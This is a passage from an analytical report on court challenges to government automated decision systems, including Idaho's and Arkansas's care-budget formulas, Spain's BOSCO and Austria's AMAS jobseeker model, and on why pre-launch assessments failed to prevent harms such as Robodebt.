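The parties then settled, and Winmill approved their agreement in January 2017. According to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, Idaho promised a new budget tool, a written health and safety standard and clearer notices, and participants gained the right to copy their scoring booklets. The department could keep using the old tool in the meantime, but participants could choose the budget they would have had under the previous system if it was higher.

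The new tool was supposed to be ready by 2019. When it wasn't, the court set a deadline of June 2022, which the department also missed. The department still had no replacement on 31 March 2025, when Winmill found it in civil contempt, meaning that it had disobeyed a court order and the court could penalize it to make it comply. His decision in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025) explains what went wrong.

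After a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three options, the department chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale. In 2021 the plaintiffs asked for its user's manual, which the publisher refused to release. Winmill ruled for the plaintiffs, and the publisher then stopped working with Idaho, so the department had to start again. Winmill considered the problem unforeseen and did not blame the department for its choice. But the old tool's copyrighted booklet had caused much the same problem in 2016, and either side could have asked about the manual before the state committed to the new scale.

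The contempt finding rested mainly on a different delay. As a condition of extra pandemic funding, federal officials wanted Idaho to run the old and new tools side by side for a time. The department decided on its own to wait until the condition expired, without looking for money to run both or asking the court for more time. Winmill still thought the contempt question was close, because the department had made serious efforts to comply.

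The department received a mild penalty: it had to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring its compliance. Winmill refused to rewrite the temporary rules on budgets, partly because he doubted that federal courts were good at supervising such reforms. In November 2024 he had appointed a special master, an outsider who helps a court with a complicated task, to work with both sides on a new tool. She was due to propose a final deadline by the end of May 2025. Pi and colleagues sensibly advise people who challenge automated systems, as the Idaho plaintiffs did, to treat putting a ruling into effect as a separate stage that needs continued pressure.

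### Arkansas's 23 groups

Until 2013, a nurse from the Arkansas department visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help to allow. The department then introduced a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but nurses still set the hours. In January 2016 it merged two home care programmes into one, ARChoices, and replaced the nurses' decisions with a set of algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs.

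Nurses still asked the questions. They scored a person's ability to do everyday tasks from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent), and recorded diagnoses, treatments and recent symptoms. The software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours that the nurse could not change.

In a system that assigns hours by group, small differences in scoring can matter a great deal. If one group gets 20 hours a week and another gets 30, a person near the boundary could lose 10 hours because a nurse scored one task a point too low, while the same mistake about someone else might change nothing. In Idaho's tool, by contrast, each answer added or subtracted a set amount.

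The department found in May 2016 that the change had cut hours for 47% of recipients, or about 4,000 people, but it had no figures on how large the cuts were. Most of the roughly 100 people who went to Legal Aid had lost 20% to 60% of their hours, though people with small cuts had less reason to call a lawyer. Under the old rules, disabled adults under 65 could get up to 56 hours a week. The new maximum was 81, but nobody had qualified for it by September 2016, and in November only 158 people were in the group that received 46 hours.

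Widespread cuts do not prove that a formula is wrong, because some nurses may have been too generous. The department could have tested the formula by asking independent experts to assess a sample of recipients and comparing their assessments with the software's results. It admitted in court documents that it had lost the data on which it had based the hours, so it could not use that data to explain them.

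Craig Cloud, who headed the division that ran the programme, and members of his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. During a federal trial in 2016, the founder of the RUGs system reached a result for one recipient that differed from the one the department's software had produced. One discrepancy does not show how common such errors were, but the department could have looked for them before launch by running test cases through its vendor's software and asking the system's designer to check the results. Diagnoses such as diabetes and cerebral palsy affected the outcome, and nurses who did not know how the software worked would have had little chance of noticing if it handled one incorrectly.

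### What the federal court decided

The trial arose from a lawsuit that Legal Aid filed in May 2016 for Bradley Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs. The department had cut their services by 43% and 22% although their medical conditions had not improved, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Legal Aid files lawsuit against DHS* (2016). Judge D. P. Marshall dismissed Ledgerwood's claim because he lacked standing at the time. He protected Jacobs's hours until the case ended but declined to stop the department from using its assessment tool (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016).

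Jacobs argued that the department had no ascertainable standards, meaning rules clear enough for people to know what they had to show. Winmill had accepted a similar argument about Idaho's undefined "health and safety" test, but Marshall ruled for the state on this claim after a three-day trial. Jacobs won only on the notices, according to the judgment in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016). Marshall gave his reasons orally, and the written judgment does not include them.

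In a 2017 order on legal fees, Marshall called the claim about standards "the core of the case". Jacobs had died by then, and he awarded her estate half the fees it requested. The department had to rewrite and expand its notices, but it could keep the formula.

### The Ledgerwood rulings on public notice

In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six other recipients tried a different argument in state court. Under Arkansas law, an agency must normally give 30 days' notice of a new rule and let the public comment. The department had published a notice about merging its programmes, but the plaintiffs said the notice did not mention that an algorithm would replace nurses' decisions. The department replied that it had substantially complied and that recipients had known about the change.

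The trial court temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and cutting their hours under RUGs, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld this order in November 2017. According to a case summary by Midpage (2017), the plaintiffs described going without food, staying in soiled clothes and facing a greater risk of falls. The Supreme Court agreed that money could not make up for such harm and that the plaintiffs were likely to win on the issue of notice.

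On 14 May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not given proper notice. He barred it from using RUGs for anyone in the state until it properly adopted the rule. Three days later, the department took an emergency rule containing the same method to a legislative committee, which approved it. The department then told the court that it had complied with the order. Griffen called this claim "manifestly preposterous", blocked the emergency rule and held the department in contempt.

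The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Justice Shawn Womack wrote for the majority that an agency facing an emergency may adopt a rule without prior notice for up to 120 days. The department had followed the required steps, and Griffen's order had not expressly prohibited an emergency rule. Chief Justice Kemp dissented, noting that the official who signed the statement of emergency had testified that she knew of no facts to support it. The majority had a good technical argument, since a court should not punish someone for breaking an unclear order, but Kemp described more realistically what the department was doing.

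In *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Supreme Court of Arkansas dismissed the department's appeal against the permanent ban as moot, without ruling on the merits, because by April 2019 the department had adopted a new rule and the trial court had lifted the ban.

### Public comment as a check before launch

Public rulemaking is a kind of pre-deployment assessment, because it gives outsiders a chance to find problems before a rule takes effect. If the Arkansas department had clearly announced in 2015 that fixed groups would replace nurses' judgement, recipients could have asked how it had chosen the hours for each group. Care workers could have described what happens to someone who needs turning in bed when nobody is there to do it. Comments like these might have revealed that senior officials did not understand the method.

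However, the law required the department only to give notice and consider comments, not to show that its formula was accurate. An agency can consider every objection and still adopt the same rule, so winning gave the plaintiffs no assurance that the next formula would be any better. Their claim was easier to prove than the one in Idaho because a judge could compare the published notice with the rule without knowing any statistics.

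Arkansas changed its system faster than Idaho, although the Idaho judgment was more searching. Arkansas stopped using RUGs within about eight months of the May 2018 ruling, while Idaho was still using its old tool, with temporary protections, nine years after Winmill found it unconstitutional.

### The replacement tool and the 2023 settlement

On 1 January 2019 Arkansas introduced the Arkansas Independent Assessment, or ARIA. Nurses employed by the company Optum asked the questions, and an algorithm placed people in tiers that determined their eligibility. The department then decided how many hours of care to give them. The tool classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the recipients' side.

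A new group of recipients sued, alleging that the department had wrongly cut off or reduced help for about 30 people who had appealed on time. If a person appealed within ten days of receiving notice, the department was supposed to continue their services until a hearing. The plaintiffs alleged that its computers were set to end or reduce services by the tenth day unless staff entered information in several offices. In *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas described these allegations and allowed the case to continue.

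Ginger Elder had been receiving about 30 hours of care a week. She appealed two days before the department issued its formal notice in March 2019 but still went without services for two months. Jacquelyn Dearmore's care fell from 143 hours a month to 103, and the department restored the hours only after she sued.

In December 2022 a federal appeals court ruled for the recipients, who were trying to hold state officials responsible (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court*, 2022). The state settled the following year for $460,000, with $120,000 going to each of the three plaintiffs and $100,000 to Legal Aid (Albarado, *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials*, 2023). The department also agreed to improve the programme for all of its roughly 11,000 participants. The plaintiffs had sued over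 their right to due process, so the case did not test whether ARIA measured people's needs accurately.

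## Two rulings of 2025, on Spain's BOSCO and Austria's jobseeker scores

Courts in Austria and Spain ruled on automated decision systems within ten days of each other in September 2025, and neither banned the system. Austria's Federal Administrative Court cleared a model that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work. Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to disclose the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Neither court had to decide whether the software treated people correctly.

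### How BOSCO checks an application

The Tribunal Supremo's judgment in the Spanish case, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), explains the discount and how BOSCO works. Vulnerable customers get 35% off their energy charge, and severely vulnerable customers 50%. Most people qualify through low household income, and the income limit is higher for some groups, such as disabled people, single parents and victims of gender violence. Large families and pensioners on the minimum retirement or disability pension qualify at any income.

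People apply to their electricity supplier, not to the government. The supplier enters the household's details into BOSCO, which has been running since November 2017. BOSCO checks these details against official records and reports that the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or cannot be checked. The supplier must follow the result.

This arrangement has the advantage of keeping certain personal data from suppliers. But BOSCO gives no reason for finding an applicant ineligible, and the applicant has no other way to get one. Applicants can complain to a consumer office, but they have to guess what went wrong.

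### The errors Civio reported

Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public bodies, compared BOSCO's results with the law and reported two errors. The software denied the discount to eligible widows, and it required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not call for.

Nobody has established how many people these errors affected. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount. Civio blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about rejections as well as the software. CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico* (September 2026) found that more than half of entitled households still do not receive the discount. Neither figure is an error rate for BOSCO, because people who never apply also go without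 the discount.

The ministry responsible for BOSCO had some evidence of testing. In 2019 it gave Civio a description of the program's functions and a set of test cases, which listed possible applicant situations and how the program would respond to each. The first judge to hear Civio's lawsuit thought these documents showed that BOSCO worked correctly.

That was too generous, because a program can pass its tests and still break the law. Suppose the designers wrongly believe that pensioners qualify only if they receive the minimum pension, when the law also accepts anyone with a low enough income. They write a test case for a poor widow on another kind of pension, with "refuse" as the expected answer. The program refuses her and so passes the test. A lawyer could find this mistake by comparing the expected answers with the regulations, without reading any code. The example is invented, and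 the judgment does not explain what caused the real error with widows.

The code is more useful for finding mistakes in situations that nobody tested. Ten yes-or-no facts about a household can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, not counting income or family size. A short list of test cases cannot cover all these combinations, but a programmer can read the rule that handles them.

### Seven years of refusals

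Civio asked for the code, technical specification and test results in September 2018. The ministry did not reply, which counted as a refusal. In February 2019 Spain's Transparency Council, which handles complaints about access to public information, ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which the council believed was protected by copyright.

Civio went to court and lost in December 2021 and again in April 2024. By then the government was relying heavily on security arguments. A senior IT official warned that attackers could study the code to find an undiscovered flaw, then use it to read sensitive personal data or mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government cybersecurity body, advised that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

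The lower courts also reasoned that secrecy did not prevent anyone from challenging a refusal, because a person could prove that they met the legal requirements regardless of how the software had reached its answer. This is correct for an individual claim, but few people are likely to sue over an electricity discount, especially without knowing why they were refused. Winning would not necessarily get the program corrected either. Australian tribunals had cancelled individual Robodebts for years while the government continued to average other people's incomes.

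The first judge also wrote that applicants BOSCO could not check were asked for documents rather than refused. But the regulations the Tribunal Supremo quoted require the supplier to reject such an application and pass on the reason BOSCO returns.

### Why the Supreme Court ordered disclosure

Civio argued that BOSCO's code was in effect a set of legal rules, so copyright could not cover it. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that BOSCO was a computer program and that the state owned the copyright.

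But under Spanish law, officials cannot refuse access just because copyright exists. They must weigh the likely harm against the public interest in disclosure. Copyright allows authors to earn money from their work and recover what they invested. The state created BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to compete in a market, so it needed that protection much less. The judges suggested that the government could reduce any remaining risk by requiring Civio to keep the code confidential or to sign an agreement limiting its use.

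The Supreme Court does not re-examine facts, so it could not reopen the finding that disclosure carried a security risk, but it could decide whether that risk justified secrecy. The Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to all software, so accepting it as sufficient would have meant that public bodies never had to disclose source code. The judges noted that BOSCO's code contained no applicants' personal data and that outside scrutiny can help uncover flaws. Spain had also published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

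In favor of disclosure, the court considered that BOSCO determined whether people in poverty received help and did not explain its refusals. Any mistake in the program would be repeated in every similar case. The court concluded that a description of BOSCO's functions was not enough for Civio to check exactly whether the program followed the law.

The Supreme Court should have answered the security argument more fully. The lower courts had accepted that an attacker might get from BOSCO into connected databases, including the tax agency's. The Supreme Court replied that the government had not described the risks well enough and that BOSCO had a narrow function, but a program with a narrow function can still be connected to very sensitive records. The court granted access to all of the code, although Civio had asked, as a fallback, for only the part that makes the decision.

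### What the ruling leaves open

The Civio foundation writes in *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* that any public algorithm affecting people's rights must now be transparent. The court's formal conclusion was only that transparency may sometimes require access to source code. Another public body could still keep its code secret if it showed a specific and serious danger. Even so, Civio won much more than the claimants in the SyRI case, because the Dutch court had refused them access to the risk models.

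The Supreme Court did not decide whether BOSCO had wrongly refused anyone. It mentioned the errors with widows and large families only as Civio's allegations. It did not order the government to review old applications, suspend the program or test it again. If Civio finds a mistake in the code, somebody will still have to bring another case or persuade the ministry to fix it.

By the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment, the government had not handed over the code. Civio made enforcing the ruling one of its goals for 2026. It had reason to expect difficulty because it had documented 324 cases between 2015 and March 2025 in which central government bodies failed to comply with transparency rulings.

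### How Austria's model sorted jobseekers

Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) wanted to direct its support to the people most likely to benefit. It tried out a model called AMAS from autumn 2018 and planned to use it nationwide from January 2021.

AMAS used regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each characteristic was linked to an outcome in past records. It placed each person in one of three main groups, using inputs that included age group, sex, education, health, care responsibilities, occupation, career history and local job market. The trade news site PPC Land describes what the AMS planned for each group.

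| Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|
| High | Mainly help to find a job quickly |
| Medium | Intensive support, with every service available |
| Low | 90% to 95% of support measures, but not expensive specialised training |

Critics objected in particular to the use of sex and care responsibilities. If employers have been less willing to hire women, a model based on past records will predict worse chances for women. The prediction may be accurate, but women's lower chances could result from discrimination. Care responsibilities raise a similar problem, because women do most unpaid care work.

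A lower score did not always mean less help, though. Suppose that the medium group covers predicted chances from 25% to 65%, and that being a woman lowers the prediction by five percentage points. A woman who would otherwise score 68% drops to 63%, which moves her from the high group to the medium group and gets her more support. Another drops from 28% to 23%, which moves her into the low group and rules out the expensive training. The same deduction helps one woman and harms the other. (The thresholds and the deduction are invented.)

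Removing sex from the model might not have solved this, because occupation and career history can act as proxies for sex. A model that overestimated women's chances could also leave some of them with too little help. Judging whether AMAS was fair would require knowing how many women moved in each direction and what happened to them afterwards.

### The ban and the appeals

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited AMAS, effective 1 January 2021. It thought the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis for the system and that AMAS came under Article 22, the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions. The AMS replied that its advisers made the decisions, but the authority cited expert reports that people tend to accept a computer's recommendation without using their own judgement.

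The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, and the authority appealed. Three years later, a higher court ordered the Federal Administrative Court to reconsider the case. The EU's Court of Justice had just ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in someone else's decision. A public body therefore could not avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve the computer's result.

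On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. It found that advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Advisers had to interview each jobseeker and consider things the model left out, such as motivation, debt and housing. They could change the jobseeker's group, and AMAS could not change it back. They could also see an explanation of the result and ask a colleague to check it. The AMS trained them to disagree with the model and monitored whether they were accepting its results too readily.

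In November 2024 Spain's data protection agency decided that BOSCO made automated decisions under Article 22, even though a supplier's employee entered the data and passed on the result. The employee had no power to change that result. Austrian advisers, by contrast, could change theirs and, according to the court, were sometimes obliged to.

### What the Austrian court did not test

Advisers who have the authority to disagree with AMAS may still not do so when it is wrong. The court saw "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite their instructions. PPC Land reports no figures on how often advisers had corrected it during the trial. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because a low correction rate could mean either that the model was accurate or that advisers were deferring to it.

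The AMS could have measured this with an experiment. Advisers would have assessed some jobseekers before seeing the model's result and others after. If they agreed with the model much more often after seeing its result, the model was influencing them. The AMS could then have followed both groups to find out whether this influence improved or worsened the advisers' judgement.

The court also did not need to measure how AMAS affected women, carers or older people, because the case was about data protection law. Researchers have looked at these questions separately. Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites two studies of the model. Allhutter and colleagues (2020) examined the model and its use of sex and care obligations, and Achterhold and colleagues (2025) evaluated parts of it using empirical data. *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job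 seekers* (2022) deals with effects that build up over time. These effects matter because a prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. If a woman misses a training course because of a low score and stays unemployed for longer, her record will make people like her look even less employable when the agency next updates its model.

Human involvement does not guarantee equal results either. Galdón-Clavell audited a public job agency in Barcelona where staff used software to search for candidates and then chose the shortlists themselves. Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached shortlists at about 79% of the men's rate. The Barcelona system worked differently from AMAS, so this is not evidence that the Austrian model was biased, but it shows why an audit needs to cover what staff do with the software's results.

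### The employment service's defence

Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, had reason to feel vindicated by the ruling. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, an Austrian news report, he says the tool was meant to get people help faster and improve their chances of finding work. He complains that critics had prejudged it, in some cases against their better knowledge. The AMS had given its advisers more power over the software than officials had in most of the other cases, and it had planned to keep nearly all support open even to the lowest group. Without a model, advisers would still have had to decide who got expensive training, and their decisions might have been just as biased and harder to check.

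The victory came too late to save the project. The ban also covered storing and processing the data, so in autumn 2020 the AMS had to delete everything it had developed, losing work worth about €2.5 million and the chance to find out, under supervision, whether the model helped people. But the authority had acted before the nationwide launch, when a mistake in the system would have been much easier to correct than after several years of use.

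Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a summary by an EU agency that studies working conditions, takes the ruling to support continued use of AMAS, but notes that the data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. Kopf, however, has said the AMS will not revive the model, and that anyone building such a tool today would probably use AI instead of regression.

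## What the assessments missed and why

In most of the nine cases, officials checked something before launch. The table lists those checks and the harm that followed. "None found" means the rulings and inquiries describe no check or warning, though one may have existed.

| System | Checks before launch | Main harm | Earlier warning | Who exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice; comparison with manual debts; a pilot after Cabinet approval | False debts | Yes, from government lawyers and policy staff | Recipients and journalists, then two lawsuits and a Royal Commission |
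| SyRI | Privacy assessment of the legislation | Secret profiling in poor districts | Yes, from the data protection authority and the Council of State | Civil society groups that sued |
| South Wales facial recognition | Written privacy and equality assessments | Face scans under rules that were too loose | None found about this software | A passer-by who sued |
| A-level algorithm | Tests on 2019 results; comparisons between groups of pupils | Wrong grades and lost university places | Yes, from MPs and from events in Scotland | Pupils, within days |
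| MiDAS | None found of its error rate or notices | False findings of fraud | In part, from a contractor | Claimants who sued, the state auditor and federal officials |
| Idaho budget tool | Statistical modelling on 733 of 3,512 records | Care budgets that were too low | None found | Recipients who sued |
| Arkansas care formula | None found | Lost hours of care | None found | Recipients who sued |
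| BOSCO | Test cases, possibly written after launch | Alleged wrongful refusals | None found | Civio |
| AMAS | A trial | None established | Yes, from critics and the data protection authority | Nobody; a court cleared it |

The last two systems cannot count as cases of failed assessment, because no court has found that BOSCO wrongly refused anyone, and the Austrian court ruled for the employment service. The comparison below therefore uses only the other seven.

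### The harms

Robodebt and MiDAS hurt people because both treated averaged wages as real ones. Robodebt's planners had a sign that the errors tended to increase debts. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a Human Services planning paper recorded in December 2014 that averaging raised debts by about 13%.

Both agencies then left the accused to prove the figures wrong. In its Robodebt letters, the department asked about pay from several years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. This detail comes from the Royal Commission's overview, as reproduced in the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Many people never had a chance to object, because the agencies wrote to old addresses or to online accounts that nobody checked.

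These harms made one another worse. By late January 2017, Human Services had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had put through the online system. An assessor who measured the error rate of averaging perfectly but expected staff to use it in only one case in ten would still have underestimated the number of false debts by a factor of more than seven. An accurate forecast required assessing the letters and the formula together.

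Good averages hid errors in individual cases. Ofqual's figures for groups of pupils looked normal while some pupils received the wrong grades, and Idaho defended its care budgets by saying that the average participant spent less than their budget. With privacy, the opposite happened, and looking at small intrusions separately hid how large they were in total. Each agency in a SyRI project considered only its own files. In South Wales, the judges weighed only the effect on Edward Bridges, not on everyone scanned.

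Nobody tested for bias in either of those privacy cases. The Hague District Court noted that 19 of 21 completed projects that predated SyRI's legislation had focused on particular neighbourhoods. A United Nations Special Rapporteur told the court that SyRI discriminated against the poorest people in the country, according to Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*. The court found only a risk of bias.

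None of the checks in the table measured distress. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that people took out loans, used credit cards or drew down their retirement savings to pay Robodebts, and that the scheme contributed to at least two suicides. Officials had studied how recipients would behave, and because of what they learned, they left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Andrews (2022) argues in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* that governments have no consistent way of measuring the human impact of their systems, and that an agency can hardly avoid a harm it does not measure.

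### Four kinds of failure

The seven cases involve four kinds of failure, and some cases involve more than one:

- **No assessment found.** This applies to MiDAS's error rate and notices, the Arkansas formula, and possible racial or sex bias in the South Wales software.
- **Assessment of the wrong object.** Dutch officials assessed the SyRI legislation but not each project as a whole. Ofqual judged fairness by comparing groups of pupils, when the most damaging errors affected individuals.
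- **A warning ignored or concealed.** This happened with Robodebt, SyRI and the A-level algorithm. It also happened in part with MiDAS, because the agency rejected its contractor's advice to have an examiner review the software's decisions.
- **An assessment overtaken by changes in use.** Idaho never recalibrated its tool, although it knew it had to do so every year. Robodebt's 2015 pilot used a manual process, and nobody properly evaluated it before the online version went into full use.

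The South Wales privacy assessment doesn't fit any of these well. The police examined the right system but reached the wrong conclusion about people's rights.

Ignoring or concealing a warning is the most common failure, with three clear cases and one partial one. A missing assessment also accounts for three, so the lead is narrow, and it may partly reflect how closely each case was investigated. Robodebt, SyRI and the A-level algorithm have the fullest records, thanks to a Royal Commission, a parliamentary inquiry and Ofqual's own reports. Most of what we know about Michigan and Arkansas comes from lawsuits, and an inquiry with the power to demand internal emails might have found warnings there too.

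### Harms that officials already knew about

Assessments often did identify the harm. On 7 November 2014, before the scheme began, David Mason, a policy official at Australia's Department of Social Services, advised that averaging did not accord with the legislation and that the resulting debts could be wrong. He could not see how anyone would defend them in a tribunal or court. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the advice also stated that the department could not let a debt calculated in this way "reach a tribunal", and that the process might discourage people from appealing. Much of what he described happened over the next five years.

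The warning weakened as it passed from Social Services to Human Services. One Social Services official later testified that she had found the proposal risible, and another said it was so bad that it made him want to swear, but neither showed displeasure at their meetings with Human Services in October 2014. Formal legal advice then took seven weeks and amounted to one cautious sentence. It arrived just before Christmas, and nobody passed its conclusion on to Human Services until the new year.

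No Dutch politician voted against the SyRI law despite the published objections, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*. Ofqual expected some grades to be too low. In these cases officials had the relevant information and, with varying degrees of honesty, decided to go ahead anyway. Ofqual had the best excuse, since no alternative was fair to everyone.

The word "missed" fits South Wales better, where the police had not looked for bias and nobody had given them evidence of it. It may also fit Arkansas, where senior officials did not understand their own formula.

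### Why the checks failed

#### Control by the sponsor

In all seven cases, the body that wanted the system also carried out or controlled most of the checks. That cannot fully explain the failures, because Austria's employment service also ran its own trial and later won in court. But Robodebt is unusually direct evidence that pressure can change an assessor's answer. One of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice reversed her position in 2017. *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) recounts that the Royal Commission called the two departments' in-house legal teams "compromised".

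An independent assessor may have no effect. The Dutch data protection authority was independent and gave clear advice, but the ministry could proceed despite it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's register of government AI, notes that impact assessments work only as well as institutional incentives and day-to-day practice allow. Andrews adds that review panels usually leave out the people a system will affect, and that staff often lack the training, time or support to apply ethical principles properly.

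#### Savings counted in advance

On 12 November 2014, five weeks before the formal legal advice, Mark Withnell of Human Services wrote that the savings from averaging would "likely approach $1b" over four years. Once a government has budgeted for savings that large, anyone who objects to the method also has to say where else the money will come from.

The savings forecast should have raised suspicion because it barely changed when the plan supposedly stopped needing new legislation. In February 2015, when ministers read that legislation was needed, Human Services expected gross savings of A$1.2 billion. The later proposal still forecast A$1.1 billion from the same 866,857 reviews. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had fundamentally changed.

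The estimate was also weak because compliance officers had already been reviewing about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year, and these had probably yielded most of the overpaid money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such forecasts and give them to the finance department to test.

Agencies in the Dutch, Michigan, Idaho and Arkansas cases were also under pressure to save or recover money. That pressure does not explain what happened in South Wales or with the A-level grades. A government can properly want savings, but an agency that needs them has a reason to avoid learning that its method is wrong.

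#### Legal and technical review kept apart

A draft Robodebt proposal from December 2014 came with a checklist that included an item on whether anyone had assessed the legal risk. It was marked "yes", but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted a lawyer in Human Services' legal division about the draft or the checklist. The email with these documents also included the planning paper with the 13% figure. A lawyer who saw the draft and the planning paper could have pointed out that the law required actual fortnightly income, so any increase caused by averaging was an error and could not count as a saving.

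The same division of work affected other systems. Michigan's contract made its supplier responsible for templates that met legal requirements, while agency staff decided what the questionnaires said. Ofqual's statisticians tested how well the algorithm predicted grades but did not test whether those predictions met legal requirements.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that, with competent, independent legal advice, Robodebt would very likely have been approved only with new legislation, if at all. That seems right only if ministers had seen the advice, since the 2014 advice never reached the Cabinet committee.

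#### Secrecy

Suppliers' secrecy was an obstacle in South Wales and at the Barcelona job agency that Galdón-Clavell audited. The agency could not see how its supplier's software matched candidates to vacancies. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "information insulation" for trade secrecy claims that keep such systems from scrutiny.

But governments caused much of the secrecy themselves. Dutch officials withheld SyRI's risk model, and Idaho claimed that its own budget formula was a trade secret, according to Pi and colleagues. This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find errors, but it cannot explain why officials with full access failed to look for them, even in Robodebt, where the central calculation was a simple division.

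#### Haste

In September 2016 Human Services expanded Robodebt from a limited online release involving about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, without having tested the screens on users. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed, among other things, a rushed timetable and a deputy secretary's unreasonable pressure on staff. Ofqual had only five months between the cancellation of exams and results day.

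Lack of time does not explain the other failures well. Dutch agencies had been developing SyRI's method for about a decade before the law took effect, and Michigan's system went live more than two years after the supplier signed its contract. Officials in both places had time for better checks but were not required to make them.

Control by the sponsor is the most common of these conditions, and pressure to save money made it more dangerous. They led to failures because no one with the power to stop a launch had to answer serious objections before it went ahead. Haste and secrecy added to the problem, but several systems would probably have failed without them.

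### Selection and hindsight

All this evidence comes from systems that ended up in serious disputes. They are a poor sample of government software, because nobody has a reason to sue over a system that works. Pi and colleagues, who narrowed 87 candidate disputes to 43, acknowledge that relying on public sources favours cases that attracted attention. They also found that people were more likely to win a remedy when the harm was tangible and they could trace it to a particular institution. A false debt meets both conditions. But a jobseeker who never hears about a training course may not know that she has lost anything, so the harms listed above probably underrepresent losses like hers.

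Selection also weakens the finding about ignored warnings. Suppose 100 government projects each attract a serious warning and five go badly wrong. Investigators will find an ignored warning in all five, even though only 5% of the warnings were right. Without knowing how often similar warnings were wrong, we cannot say that officials should have stopped whenever they received one.

Departments have good reason not to treat every warning alike. The House of Commons Education Committee said that the grading system could disadvantage certain groups, a prediction that might not come true. Mason said that a calculation did not match the law, and another lawyer could have checked that claim within days. A department can act on an objection like his without estimating the odds that the system will fail.

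Hindsight is another difficulty, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The two main inquiries into Robodebt disagreed about Scott Morrison for related reasons. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why the plan no longer needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered what he could realistically have noticed at the time, and did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. The Cabinet committee had met for four to six hours at a stretch over six to eight weeks, relying on short summaries of each proposal, and departmental heads had signed off on the details.

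Justice Murphy drew a similar distinction when he approved the first Robodebt settlement, before the Royal Commission's evidence came out. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but said it was quite another thing to prove they "actually knew" the scheme was unlawful.

Relying on documents written before launch reduces the problem of hindsight. Mason's advice and the Dutch data protection authority's 2012 objections were written without it, but hindsight can still affect the choice of these documents from thousands of others, since the officials who received them did not know which ones would matter. The case against Michigan is more open to this criticism because there is much less evidence that its officials understood the risks before launch.

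Nobody has counted the assessments that worked, and the available records would make it hard to do so. When an official fixes a formula before launch, the flaw harms nobody and there may be no public record of it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes an entry in a Dutch algorithm register that stated only "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes" (a FRAIA is an assessment of fundamental rights). Readers could not tell from the entry who had taken part or what they had found.

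Some findings are never published. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American government's model for identifying children at risk. The auditors found that the model predicted something other than the harm it was supposed to prevent, because many abused children never entered the programme whose records it used. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

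Published assessments may be just as unrepresentative as lawsuits, but skewed toward systems that pass. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study that found audit reports from only 5% of the employers covered, and 96% of the published audits reported passing results. Employers may have withheld some audits with bad results, so that pass rate is weak evidence of how often such software is fair.

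## Whether today's assessment duties would have caught the failures

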